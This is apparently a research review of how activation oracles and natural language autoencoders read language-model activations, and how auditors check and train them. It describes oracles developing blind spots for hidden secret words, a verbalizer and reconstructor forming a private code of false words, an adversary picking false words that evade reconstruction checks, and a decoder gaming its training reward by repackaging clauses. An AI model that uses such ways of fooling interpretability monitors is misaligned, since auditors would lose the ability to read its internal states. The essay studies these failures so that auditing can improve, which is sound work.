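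The 59% figure rules out a single default answer, because the oracle reported missing information for some phrases and not for others. Its answer apparently depended on the wording and hardly at all on the underlying problem. The activations may not have contained the difference between problems; the researchers did not train a probe to check.

Oracles sometimes detect a state that the text doesn't reveal. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a target's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, its text stayed almost the same. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read only the text did not. However, the oracle's training data includes personas of this kind, so it may do much worse on questions unlike those it trained on.

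### Readings that follow nearby words

A stable reading can be true of the text without showing that the decoder has read anything beyond it. Jakkli and colleagues took cases in which an oracle had correctly named why a target model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. They edited an earlier step to give the model a different reason, but left the tokens that the oracle read unchanged. After this edit, an oracle that reads the model's state should change its answer.

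In one case, the target model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used the identity (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *a*² − *b*², and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle received activations only from a full stop, the word "Wait" and the comma after it. Its answer correctly changed from algebraic identities to digit checking, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before those tokens. Across 15 edited passages, whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it read.

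This doesn't show what the oracle was reading, because in a case like this the keyword also describes the model's reasoning. Many of the edits also had unintended effects, making the target stop backtracking altogether or backtrack for a reason unrelated to the edit.

This experiment did not measure agreement, and its results don't imply a particular agreement rate. If nearby words are easy to recover, repeated samples would probably agree on "units digit". Resampling would then not distinguish an oracle that reads the model's reason from one that only repeats the keyword.

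### Words that an oracle learns not to name

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* comes closer to measuring agreement on wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book", then trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy. The oracles tended to be worse at naming the word hidden by the copy they had trained on. On target models that gave hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same one.

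The information still reached these oracles. When the target was giving a hint, a linear probe near an oracle's last layer identified the hidden word about 93% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But when the researchers applied the leaf oracle's output layer at the same point, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788 among possible tokens, compared with 3 for the ordinary oracle. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 made the right word 1.5 to 3 times as probable. The blind spot therefore arises mainly when the oracle turns that information into words.

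The researchers recorded the probability of each possible answer word but did not draw repeated samples. At a sampling temperature of 1, these probabilities give a good estimate of the agreement rate:

| Oracle reading hints about "leaf" | Average probability of its top word | Average probability of "leaf" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original model | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Trained on the "moon" model | 0.89 | 0.69 |
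| Trained on the "leaf" model | 0.86 | 0.28 |

The leaf oracle would agree with itself slightly more than the ordinary oracle, although it gives the right word less than half as much probability.

Averages over all five words are more mixed. When the target gave hints, the entropy at the answer word rose from 1.9 for the ordinary oracle to 3.1 for oracles trained on the same secret. Their samples would vary more, giving an auditor some warning. When the target was trained to refuse and an auditor asked for the word outright, entropy instead fell from 5.7 to 0.2 between the same two kinds of oracle. Entropy can't be smaller than −ln of the largest probability, so an average of 0.2 means that the top word had an average probability of at least 0.82. Entropy was just as low for oracles trained on other secrets, so high agreement would not identify the oracle with the blind spot.

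Comparing oracles with different training could reveal an error that one oracle repeats. The researchers also made a target model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". On that model's hints, the leaf oracle gave "moon" a probability of 0.239 and "leaf" only 0.011, while the moon oracle gave "leaf" 0.069. Sampling the leaf oracle again would mostly miss "leaf" again.

### Checks that change the activation

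An auditor can find out whether an answer depends on the activation by changing the activation and asking again. What this reveals depends on the replacement:

| Replacement | What stays the same | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activation | The question | Default answers and answers from the decoder's own knowledge | Text inversion |
| An activation from unrelated text | The question and the type of input | Defaults that appear only when there is an activation to read | Text inversion |
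| An activation from the same words in another context | The question and the words at those positions | Answers based only on those words | Answers based on keywords just before them |
| An activation from the same text in a model with different training | The question and the whole text | Answers based only on the text | Conclusions that the decoder draws but the target doesn't |

Jakkli and colleagues tested an oracle on subjects that Qwen3 models avoid, both with and without the target model's activations. With activations, the oracle distinguished politically sensitive subjects from ordinary ones every time. But it revealed censored information more readily without them, and its answers about Falun Gong and Tiananmen Square were sometimes better. Its correct answers were therefore weak evidence that it had read anything from the target. The researchers suspect that training the oracle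 to answer questions had partly undone the model's censorship.

They also gave the text alone to a model without activations. On most of the sensitive prompts, an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation did about as well as the oracle. For questions about why a target was about to backtrack, a language model that saw only the tokens at that point was right in none of 181 cases, but it was right in 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. In those 51 cases, an oracle could have answered correctly from the text alone.

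If the activation is removed, the oracle may produce replies that it would not give for any real activation, because its training examples contain activations and an empty input is unfamiliar. Using an activation from other text avoids this problem, provided that the text really is unrelated. Dingeto checked a probe by scoring it against the activation in the next row of the dataset and got 0.163, well above chance. Neighbouring rows often came from the same document, and using the activation from half the dataset away lowered the score to chance.

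Neither of these checks would have revealed the flaw in the oracle's answers in the missing-information test, because the answers varied from phrase to phrase and so seemed to depend on the activation. In fact they hardly depended on the problem, but showing this required activations from the same words in another context.

An auditor can also check whether the oracle finds an answer that the text certainly contains. In the walk-or-drive experiment, Jo decided in advance to count a question's results only if it recovered the target's stated recommendation in roughly 10 of 16 cases. The open question recovered it in 3 cases when the oracle read a single token. A majority vote over answers from five different tokens, rather than repeated samples, also recovered it in only 3.

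### What one mention is worth

Controls make it possible to say how strong a piece of evidence is. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran NLAs on models with different secret words and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each word. Most words rarely appeared in descriptions of models with other secrets. But for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that were hiding something else. The likelihood ratio for a mention of "book" is therefore

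$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{mention} \mid \text{the secret is "book"})}{P(\text{mention} \mid \text{the secret is another word})} \le \frac{1}{0.40} = 2.5$$

The limit holds because the ratio's numerator is a probability, which can't exceed 1. Suppose an auditor considers 20 words equally likely to be the secret. The odds on "book" start at 1 to 19, and a mention raises them to at most 2.5 to 19, so its probability rises from 5% to at most about 12%. If a word appeared in 50% of the descriptions of its own model and 1% of the descriptions of the others, the ratio would be 50, and a mention would raise the word's probability to 72%. Without the control, the two mentions would look equally convincing. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that false mentions explained why the models hiding "book" and "song" had scored so much better than many of the others.

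The 40% figure counts every description in which at least one of the four samples contained "book", so it doesn't measure agreement. If the samples were independent, each would mention "book" about 12% of the time, and at least three of the four would do so in only 0.6% of cases, so requiring agreement would remove nearly all the false mentions. If some activations produced "book" in every sample, at least three of the four could mention it in as many as 40% of cases, in which case requiring agreement would remove none of the false mentions.

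To tell these situations apart, an auditor would have to compute agreement the same way for real and control activations. Suppose 18 of 20 samples from the model under investigation contain "book", and models hiding "book" reach this level 90% of the time. If 30 of 100 control activations also reach it, the likelihood ratio is 3. If none do, the true control rate is probably below 3%, which would put the ratio above 30. Sampling the original activation more often can't make up for having too few controls.

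Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a control of this kind when they looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. Their rule flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and they treated this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. The flagging rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. But two in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% might not differ from ordinary use.

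### Reconstruction as a check on claims

Rebuilding an activation from an NLA's description tests the description without repeated sampling, but it is a weak test of any single claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the input text damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims.

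Šekrst and Geld argue that the pattern reflects how close a claim is to the text, not whether it is true. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to locate the activation. The second could be false, and it would affect the score only as much as its wording changed the rebuilt vector.

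Their argument allows for some sensitivity to truth, because a related false claim is often partly true. An NLA's invented reference to Korean royal annals still implies that the text concerns Korean history, so deleting it also removes correct information. But a score that rewards the correct part doesn't show that the source is invented. The deletion test also didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning, such as the one about softening bad news.

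#### The audit of 1,517 claims

Dingeto replaced claims instead of deleting them. The audit scores the match between the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ and the original *h* on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect recovery is 1:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - f}{1 - f}$$

Here *f* is the average cosine similarity between rebuilt activations and mismatched ones. A claim counts as grounded if replacing it with a false alternative lowers the score by more than a threshold. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 4.2% of the 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

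These figures depend on edits that change only the intended claim. One language model often changed more than that, which inflated the grounded share about sevenfold. For the audit, Dingeto used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time. The method also misses content. In a related check, it recovered a topic only 28% of the time when the activation did contain it. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7% or 8%.

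The score mostly depends on the general subject. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of its score, while masking the content words left 4%. A probe also recovered specific facts poorly from the activations, so many of the details the NLA supplied were probably absent from them.

False words can even raise a description's reconstruction score. Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, so the correct description was always known. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror. This description scored 0.94, and replacing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score. The verbalizer and reconstructor had trained together, and the false words had become a private code that the reconstructor relied on.

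Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. A separately trained reconstructor exposed them. When it was used, the share of code-carrying claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. The Claude NLAs showed little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the NLAs' descriptions, or translating them into French, reduced reconstruction quality only slightly.

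#### Choosing between rival accounts

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether the reconstructor can distinguish a true account from a false one. The researcher took NLA descriptions for 40 conversations, treated them as true, and compared each with up to eight alternatives. In each comparison, the account that produced the rebuilt activation closer to the original counted as the reconstructor's choice.

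The true account won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent alternatives that contained false claims. A separate model wrote these alternatives, and they counted only if a judge confirmed that their meaning had changed. When the alternative had one falsified claim, the true account won 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), which is consistent with guessing.

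The reconstructor was much more sensitive to wording than to truth. In one conversation, the rival changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Changing one claim in this way increased the angle between the rebuilt and original activations by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. Substituting the description of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

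The test may understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones, because it treats the NLA's original description as correct. In Dingeto's tests of a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, about 75% of the claims in a randomly chosen description were false. If the descriptions in the new test contained similar errors, some rivals replaced one false claim with another, so neither version should have won. There is also some sign that the reconstructor favours true claims. The original won 60% of the time against confirmed falsehoods, but only 48% to 51% of the time against mechanical word changes that weren't designed to falsify a claim.

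Sampling more descriptions doesn't solve the problem. Dingeto sampled five for each activation and had a separate judge pick the most truthful, but the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%. An agreement score would have the same limit, because it can't recover a true detail that none of the samples contains.

### Weak checks over many claims

A check that is unreliable for a single claim can still be useful over many. If the reconstructor scores the true account above the false one 60% of the time, its result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.6/0.4). An auditor who thought two accounts equally likely would then be only 60% confident in the higher-scoring one. But over 100 independent comparisons, a 60% success rate is two standard errors above chance. The check could therefore help a researcher compare two NLAs or find out whether a change in training has made descriptions more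 truthful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test also worked at this level, across many texts. A reconstructor that always rejects the description of another conversation can at least detect when a description is unrelated to the activation.

Aggregate results are less reassuring when someone chooses descriptions for their scores. In a test on a small language model, Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in a description with whichever false word gave the highest reconstruction score. This lowered the score by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.173 for a random false word, so the adversary avoided about 87% of the penalty. NLA training creates a similar pressure even without an adversary, because it rewards the verbalizer for whichever wording gives the best reconstruction.

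## Training decoders to abstain or to claim less

Agreement and the checks on it leave the decoder unchanged and sort its readings afterwards. Researchers could instead train the decoder to produce fewer bad readings by teaching it to abstain, hedge or claim less. A decoder that abstains outputs "can't tell" when the activation doesn't support an answer. One that hedges always answers, but states a confidence that matches how often it is right. One that claims less also always answers, but leaves out details it would probably get wrong.

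The invented readings below are of an activation from a notice about a Korean-language event. The decoder can detect that a university is involved but not which one.

| Decoder | Reading | What a test should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "The event is at Loyola Chicago." | Accuracy |
| Abstains | "The activation doesn't show which university it is." | How often it declines unanswerable questions, and how often it declines answerable ones |
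| Hedges | "The event is at Loyola Chicago (10% confident)." | ECE and AUROC |
| Claims less | "The event is at a university." | The share of its claims that are true, and how many true claims remain |

An auditor can make a hedging decoder abstain by discarding answers whose stated confidence falls below a threshold, just as they could with agreement. A decoder that claims less doesn't indicate which of its remaining claims are false.

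No published study appears to have trained an activation decoder to abstain and then tested whether it does so on the right questions. So far, researchers have mostly tried to reduce false or vague claims.

### Why decoders always answer

Every example in Karvonen and colleagues' training mix has a target answer, which is "Yes" or "No" for the classification questions. In the largest task, the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens of text before or after the activations it receives, and it may receive only one activation. A single activation will rarely determine 20 tokens, but the target is always the exact text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* argues that the answers to the questions about instructions are also often hard to retrieve from the activations, so training on these questions may encourage guessing.

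This kind of training rewards the oracle for the probability it gives the target answer. When the activation doesn't determine the answer, the best strategy is to spread probability over the possible answers according to how often each is right. "I can't tell" is never the target, so it gets almost no probability. The oracle's uncertainty can then show up in how much its samples vary, but not in the wording of any one of them.

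Scoring can discourage abstention too. If a true claim earns *r* points, a false one *w* and no claim *a*, then making a claim pays only if its probability *p* of being true satisfies

$$p > \frac{a - w}{r - w}$$

When refusals and wrong answers both earn 0, the threshold is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports the same problem in ordinary language models, whose standard training gives them no incentive to admit uncertainty.

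Zhao and colleagues measured how often question-trained decoders decline to answer. They retrained an activation oracle and a decoder like Pan and colleagues' on 331,520 questions, all of which had answers, and tested them on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Both answered at least 99.9% of the test questions but earned less than half of the available marks.

NLAs do the same for a different reason. The reconstruction reward doesn't penalise false additions. In Dingeto's template stories, some details appear only after the point where the NLA reads the activation, so the activation can't contain them. The NLAs confidently filled in these details anyway, and were right no more often than chance.

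Letting an oracle answer "not sure" may not help. Jakkli and colleagues, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked what the target model was uncertain about and added "if no say not sure". The oracle often replied that the model was uncertain about its calculations. The instruction reserved "not sure" for cases where the target had no doubts, so it didn't cleanly test whether the oracle would abstain when it couldn't tell. Another reply, "The assistant is not sure if it is missing any information", could describe the target's uncertainty or the oracle's own. A decoder trained to abstain would need wording that distinguishes the two.

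### Questions that the activation can answer

Bauer and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to guess by replacing the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that part. Sonnet saw only the text and had to guess what the activations contained, so some questions may still be unanswerable.

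They evaluated the result on AObench, their set of 11 tests for oracles. Replacing only the question set raised the overall chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. The full recipe reached 0.435.

AObench's hallucination score, where higher is better, averages four of the tests after putting them on a common scale:

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Not Obviously Wrong | Whether the oracle invents specific details that the context doesn't support |
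| Identify Problem Domain | Whether it gets the subject completely wrong, such as hen houses instead of ice cubes |
| Detect Missing Info | Whether it notices that the target model lacks a key fact |
| Predict Hidden Number | Whether it can name the numbers in an equation from the equation's activations |

The whole recipe, not just the new questions, raised this score from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score is an average, so if the tests are weighted equally, the 15.8-point rise could mean a gain of about 16 points on every test, or 63 points on one test and none on the others.

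The score combines caution with ability, so an oracle that became better at reading numbers would improve its score without becoming more careful about what it claims. The blog version of *Building Better Activation Oracles* adds that oracles may be unable to extract the missing information at all. If so, "I can't tell" would be the right response on that test, but none of the 11 tests is designed to reward it. The post calls the reduction in hallucinations marginal and the reduction in vagueness significant.

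### Learning from a judge's preferences

Bauer and colleagues also tried to improve a finished oracle with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input. For a preferred output $z^+$ and a rejected one $z^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(z^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^-)}\right]\right)$$

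Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The training was unstable and often ended in mode collapse, where a model produces nearly the same output for many different inputs. Collapse would also make agreement useless as a check, because repeated samples would match each other regardless of what the activation contained.

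Next they tried reinforcement learning, with a language model judging each answer on five criteria:

- The answer changes when the oracle receives activations from a meaningfully different context.
- It is specific and could be shown to be false.
- It adds some insight.
- It isn't obviously wrong.
- It follows the instructions.

An honest answer of "I can't tell" would fail the first three. The training improved some test scores and lowered others, and the researchers doubted that the resulting oracle was more useful. The main obstacle was that the judge could not reliably tell good readings from bad ones, even with explicit criteria. The researchers wrote in their blog post that using a language model as a judge in this way seems "a bit doomed".

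#### Preferences that a judge can check

Preference training worked better for Zhao and colleagues, whose judge could check each output against the original text. Their decoder reconstructs the text, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction. For each activation, they sampled eight reconstructions and paired the best with the worst. Gist and details each counted for 35% of the score, and matching names and numbers counted for 30%. Four rounds of DPO raised the average test score for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.458 to 0.608.

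They also asked for the patient's name in 250 one-sentence medical summaries, a kind of text that was not in the training data. The last column is the remainder after correct and invented names:

| Decoder | Correct name | Invented name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Pan and colleagues' type | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| Zhao and colleagues', before DPO | 0% | 6% | 94% |
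| Zhao and colleagues', after DPO | 3% | 10% | 87% |

Nobody trained the system to abstain, though the two lower rows look like abstention. The model that answers the questions was even instructed, during training and in the main tests, never to say that it couldn't tell. Invented names were already rare before DPO, so the more likely cause is the separation of reading from answering. If the reconstruction leaves out the name, the answering model has no name to repeat. The summaries describe only ten fictional patients, so the test covers few names.

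DPO lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, which is what the answering model scores with no text. On the main test, it raised the share of reconstructions that were mostly repetition from 0.6% to 28.4%. The method also amounts to deliberate text inversion, so its success doesn't extend to claims about a model's reasoning, which can't be checked against a source text.

#### Rewards that the decoder can game

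Dingeto tried to train an NLA to make claims that the reconstruction depends on, first by keeping only high-scoring descriptions and then by reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the training score, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The training score counted clauses, and the NLA had learned to merge and repackage its sentences. For example, a clause that joins an invented name to a correct subject may pass only because the subject is correct.

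Dingeto then changed the target model instead of the decoder. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers during the target's training to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. New NLAs trained on these targets stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time in the template stories. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, they did so 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never for a control. RECAP makes more questions answerable but doesn't teach a decoder to recognise the unanswerable ones, and an auditor can't use it on a model that someone else has already trained.

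### Rewarding accurate claims in NLA descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing made the most direct attempt to reduce false claims in NLAs. They took three NLAs that had finished 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and trained them for another 50 with an extra reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text up to the activation, four continuations of up to 40 tokens each, and eight descriptions of the same activation. It gave each description a score *s* from 1 to 9, with equal weight on claims about the text and claims about what would come next. Claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, neither raised nor lowered the score.

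The reward for each description became

$$R = R_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.0213 \cdot \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

A score of 9 adds 0.0213, a score of 1 subtracts the same amount, and a score of 5 changes nothing. The researchers chose the constant so that the accuracy term would account for about half the variation in reward, and they phased it in over the first 25 rounds.

In descriptions from 1,000 documents, claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The NLAs did not get meaningfully worse on the other tests, except that Opus's vagueness rating rose from 3.2 to 3.6.

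Accuracy here is the share of checkable claims that are correct, so an NLA can raise it by making fewer claims. Suppose a description contains ten claims, four of them true. If training removes five false claims and one true one, accuracy rises from 40% to 75%, but the reader loses a quarter of the true content. The other tests are somewhat reassuring because they require the NLA to reveal facts such as a writer's first language, but they don't measure how many true claims were lost.

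The exception was a test in which the researchers added a concept to Qwen3-8B's activations and checked whether the NLA mentioned it. The NLA did so less often after the accuracy training. The researchers don't explain the decline, but the reward may have caused it. The added concept is in the activation but not in the text, so a judge that sees only the text would treat a mention of it as an invention. The reward could also suppress true readings that auditors value, such as the early references to Russian in readings of Claude's activations.

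#### When accuracy training lasts too long

Bazzani and Mossing kept the accuracy training short because applying it throughout had made the descriptions vague and hedged. For a short music listing tagged "indie, folk, psychedelic", the ordinary NLA's description included an invented blog in Washington DC and an invented song called "Golden boy". The version with longer accuracy training described a "Music listing involving release or artist context".

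A vague description can be the best choice even when the judge gives it little credit. Suppose a description is a single claim that scores 9 if it is specific and right, 1 if it is specific and wrong, and 3 if it is vague. By the earlier formula, being specific raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above (3 − 1)/(9 − 1), or 25%. In Dingeto's tests on a different Qwen model, a probe recovered specific details only about 6% of the time. An NLA that could do no better would score higher on average by leaving them out.

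The hedged wording isn't calibrated either. A hedge like "likely university setting" would be calibrated only if claims marked "likely" were true at some consistent rate, and training didn't reward that.

### Training for calibration and abstention

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues propose training oracles for calibration, so that they admit uncertainty instead of giving vague or invented answers. Jakkli and colleagues knew of no previous attempt to train oracles specifically against these problems. Torrielli and colleagues see this as complementing their own methods, which work on existing oracles.

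One way to do it would be to have the oracle state a confidence *c* with each answer and penalise it by the Brier score. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, claiming certainty costs 0.60 on average and stating 40% costs 0.24. The oracle would need graded answers about many different secrets.

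Training a decoder to abstain requires examples where "I can't tell" is the right answer. Dingeto's template stories provide some, because the researcher knows which details come too late to be in the activation. Questions paired with activations from unrelated text could provide more, but they might be too easy, because the decoder could learn to detect a mismatch in subject, such as a question about plates and an activation about ice cubes. Harder and more useful examples would use activations from text that is on the right subject but lacks the detail in question.

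#### Abstention in ordinary language models

For ordinary language models, researchers usually find out which questions a model gets wrong and train it to answer those with "I don't know". In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that lucky guesses and formatting errors mislabel some questions as known or unknown, which can make the model refuse too much or keep inventing answers. They fitted a probe that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer will be right, and trained the model only on the quarter of questions where the probe was most certain. For Qwen3-8B, a score that combines helpfulness on known questions with abstention on unknown ones rose from 75.0 to 77.6 out of 100 on general-knowledge questions, but only from 21.0 to 21.7 on a much harder set.

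Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, train part of a single layer to make models abstain, and report 30% to 40% fewer hallucinations on short questions. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) instead trains models to check their own answers, which reduces false answers while keeping the number of questions they answer mostly the same.

These methods require known right answers, which researchers rarely have for activations. Even if a decoder abstained correctly, that wouldn't show whether the activation lacked the information or the decoder couldn't read it.

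### Agreement as a training label

Agreement could supply training data without an answer key. *Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests training the oracle on questions about topics that recur across NLA descriptions. The oracle would then get fewer questions that its activations can't answer. But every question would still have an answer, so the oracle wouldn't learn to abstain. The recurring topics would also tend to be broad.

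Recurring topics can also be false. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found false mentions of "book" in descriptions of models that were hiding other words. If an NLA repeated such a mention across samples of one activation, a question written from it would train the oracle to answer "book".

For abstention, researchers could go further and use agreement as the label. They would sample ten answers to each question, keep the most common one as the training target if at least eight agree, and otherwise make the target "I can't tell". For ordinary language models, some researchers already use semantic entropy to sort questions into known and unknown in a similar way, as An and colleagues describe. Nobody appears to have tried it on a decoder. The effect would depend on whether the most common answer was right:

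| | Samples agree | Samples vary |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer is right | Learns to give a right answer | Learns to withhold a right answer |
| Most common answer is wrong | Learns to give a wrong answer | Learns to abstain |

On the secret-word task, the labels would be fairly good. With Bauer and colleagues' threshold, about 94% of the answers used as targets would be correct. The larger problem would be lost coverage, since about 35% of the "I can't tell" labels would fall on questions the oracle had answered correctly.

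The labels would be much worse where the oracle has a strong default. Suppose the oracle that answered "10" to Jakkli and colleagues' arithmetic problems gave that answer 95% of the time on each problem. At least eight of ten samples would then agree on about 99% of the problems, and their training target would be "10". The remaining 1% would get "I can't tell", and the true result would never be a target. Training would therefore strengthen the default and remove any probability the oracle still assigned to the right number.

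Such an error would be harder to detect after training. Resampled answers would agree even more often, and an auditor might put more trust in the answers the oracle still gave because it now declined other questions. Generating new labels from the trained oracle would repeat the mistake.

One of An and colleagues' comparison methods avoids this by combining agreement with an answer key. It samples ten answers to each question and keeps only questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. A question the model consistently gets wrong is then labelled "I don't know", whereas agreement alone would have counted it as known. Researchers without an answer key could at least reject a label if the decoder gives the same answer just as consistently for activations from unrelated text. This would remove fixed defaults such as "10", but not errors that depend on the wording near the activation.
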